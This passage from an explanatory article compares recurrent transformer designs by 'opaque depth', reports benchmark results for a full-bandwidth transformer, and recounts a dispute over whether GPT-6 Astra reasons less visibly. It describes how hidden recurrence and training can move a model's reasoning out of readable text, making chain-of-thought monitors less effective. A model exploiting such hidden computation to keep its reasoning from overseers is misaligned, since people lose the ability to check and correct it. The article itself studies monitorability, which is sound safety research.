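| Design | What returns to the first layer | Longest unread calculation | Internal state over time? |
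|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | A token | 1 pass | No |
| Looped transformer, 4 rounds | A token | 4 passes | No |
| Abstract chain of thought, 1,000 steps | A token with no human meaning | 1,000 passes | No |
| Coconut, 1,000 steps | Hidden values | 1,000 passes | Yes |

Models described as "looped" can have different kinds of recurrence. Sheffield and colleagues describe a variant in which different rounds share one cache. The first round for a new token can then use results from the last round for an earlier token, so a result can return to the first round without becoming text. Depth in this variant grows with the number of tokens, as it does in Coconut.

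### The full-bandwidth transformer

A model can also write ordinary text and pass on hidden values at the same time. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, combine each new token with the values that the last layer produced one step earlier:

next input = (W₁ × previous hidden values) ⊙ gate(W₂ × token code)

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, the gate converts each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ means multiplying the two lists number by number. The hidden values supply the content, and the token determines how much of each number gets through. In the paper's models, the list has 1,536 numbers. The extra work is less than 1% of the computation for each token.

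Training is harder because a transformer normally trains on all positions of a text at once, but here each step needs the hidden values from the step before. To get around this, Wang and colleagues run the network over the whole text two or three times. Each run after the first uses the previous run's hidden values, shifted one position to the right. Most of the training uses single runs, and the repeated runs come near the end. With only one or two runs, the feedback became unstable when it continued for longer than it had in training. Using three runs in 3% of the training batches fixed this.

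The models have a billion parameters and were trained on up to 400 billion tokens. The table gives their scores in percent after further training to follow instructions. The three middle columns are for the same full-bandwidth model, and "second reading" means the network also processes the prompt twice.

| Test | Standard, 400 billion tokens | Feedback off | Feedback on | Feedback on, second reading | Standard, 1 trillion tokens |
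|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 68.4 | 68.1 | 70.7 | 73.1 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 46.4 | 45.4 | 49.0 | 48.8 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 44.9 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 40.3 | 40.2 | 41.4 | 42.3 | 41.9 |

Switching on the feedback improved all four scores, by 0.7 to 3.6 points. The comparison with the standard model in the first column is less fair, because the repeated runs meant training took about 1.5 times as much compute for the same number of tokens. A version with fewer repeated runs did slightly worse on MATH-500 with feedback than without, unless it read the prompt twice. The gains are modest, and nobody has published a test of this design on a large model.

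Before it was trained on instructions, the model often wrote shorter solutions when feedback was on. Wang and colleagues expected this, since the model can keep results in its hidden values instead of writing them down. The effect was weaker after the model was trained on examples of ordinary written reasoning.

They also state that feedback adds no depth to text generation, while Sheffield and colleagues count the design among the deepest. The first claim is about total depth, and the second is about opaque depth, the number of passes in a row with no readable token between them. An ordinary transformer can already make 1,000 passes in a row over 1,000 tokens, but each pass is linked to the next only by a token that people can read. The full-bandwidth transformer makes the same number of passes and adds a second path between them that people can't read. Its total depth is the same, but its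 opaque depth is about a thousand times greater. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a chain of thought harder to monitor.

The new internal state doesn't hold any information that the text and the weights lack, because the same tokens always lead to the same hidden values. Like an ordinary transformer, this model couldn't pick a random word in a game of Hangman and keep it private. It can do more calculation without writing it out, but recovering the hidden values requires repeating that calculation.

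Repeating the computation exactly takes one pass per token, in order. In a test on four solutions to maths problems, averaging 420 tokens each, Wang and colleagues found a much quicker approximation. After three passes over the whole text, the rebuilt cache differed from the original by about 1.2%, and the model's most likely next token was the same at 99.88% of positions. Rounding caused an error of about 1% even with the original hidden values.

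This suggests that the model made little use of very long hidden calculations. If a result had depended on hundreds of passes in a row, three runs could not have reproduced it. Four texts are a small sample, though, and training ran the feedback over only two steps at a time. Longer training on problems that reward hidden calculation might produce a model that uses much more of the available depth.

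### The dispute over Astra

In September 2026, the question of hidden recurrence came up about GPT-6 Astra, a widely used model. *Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026), published on 2 September, said that the news site The Information had just reported on a new OpenAI technique that makes models reveal less of their thinking. The report concerned Astra, and *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites it for the claim that Astra is a looped transformer. Sheffield and colleagues consider this possible but unconfirmed.

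Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reported that safety researchers thought Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. She also noted that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote Korbak et al. (2025), which asked developers to evaluate and report how well people can monitor their models. OpenAI acknowledged "the decrease in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability" in its own report on the model, which *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes.

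Pachocki said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If he measured depth between tokens, this rules out a design like Coconut or the full-bandwidth transformer, which would be hundreds or thousands of times as deep in a long text. It doesn't rule out a loop, because a model that runs 60 layers four times is twice as deep as one with 120 ordinary layers.

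GPT-4 is also an old model to compare with. Sheffield and colleagues think that OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor. From trends in open models and in training compute, they estimate that depth grows by a factor of about 1.22 a year, so a doubling would normally take about three and a half years and a tripling about five and a half.

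Critics can also object that depth is a poor guide to how much a model can work out without writing, because some deep computations do very little. Each layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro twice runs a procedure with a depth of 100 that has no learned weights and only rescales 16 numbers. Over 61 layers, this adds 2 × 61 × 100 = 12,200 to the model's depth, more than everything else combined. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition, since nobody thinks the model could use the procedure to reason. The bounds for Google's models are similarly odd, at 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B but only 13,750 for the larger Gemma 4 31B.

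These errors are at most a few-fold. They don't matter much for recognising a design that is a thousand times as deep, but they matter in a dispute about a factor of two or three.

### Doing more with the same depth

A more serious weakness of depth as a measure is that it only limits what a model can do between tokens, while training determines how much of that limit the model uses. For example, developers can train a model to do in a single pass several steps it used to write out, which removes those steps from the text without changing the model's depth.

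Ordinary progress seems to have a similar effect. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), co-authored by Pachocki, found that some changes in architecture make models better at solving problems without a chain of thought. So does lower perplexity, which means that the model predicts text better before any later training. In December, draganover collected evidence from several sources and also found a strong correlation between perplexity and this ability.

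Pachocki's statement about Astra can therefore be true even though the model writes down less of its reasoning. A better-trained network of the same depth may finish in one pass what an older one had to spread over many tokens. The first premise still holds for such a model but covers fewer tasks, because fewer are too long for one pass.

Testing directly what a model can do without writing avoids this problem but has others. Sheffield and colleagues note that a model may perform below its ability when it has to answer immediately, while training it specially for the test may give it new abilities. Developers also can't run the test until they have trained the model, whereas they can calculate the depth from the design beforehand, when the design is still easy to change.
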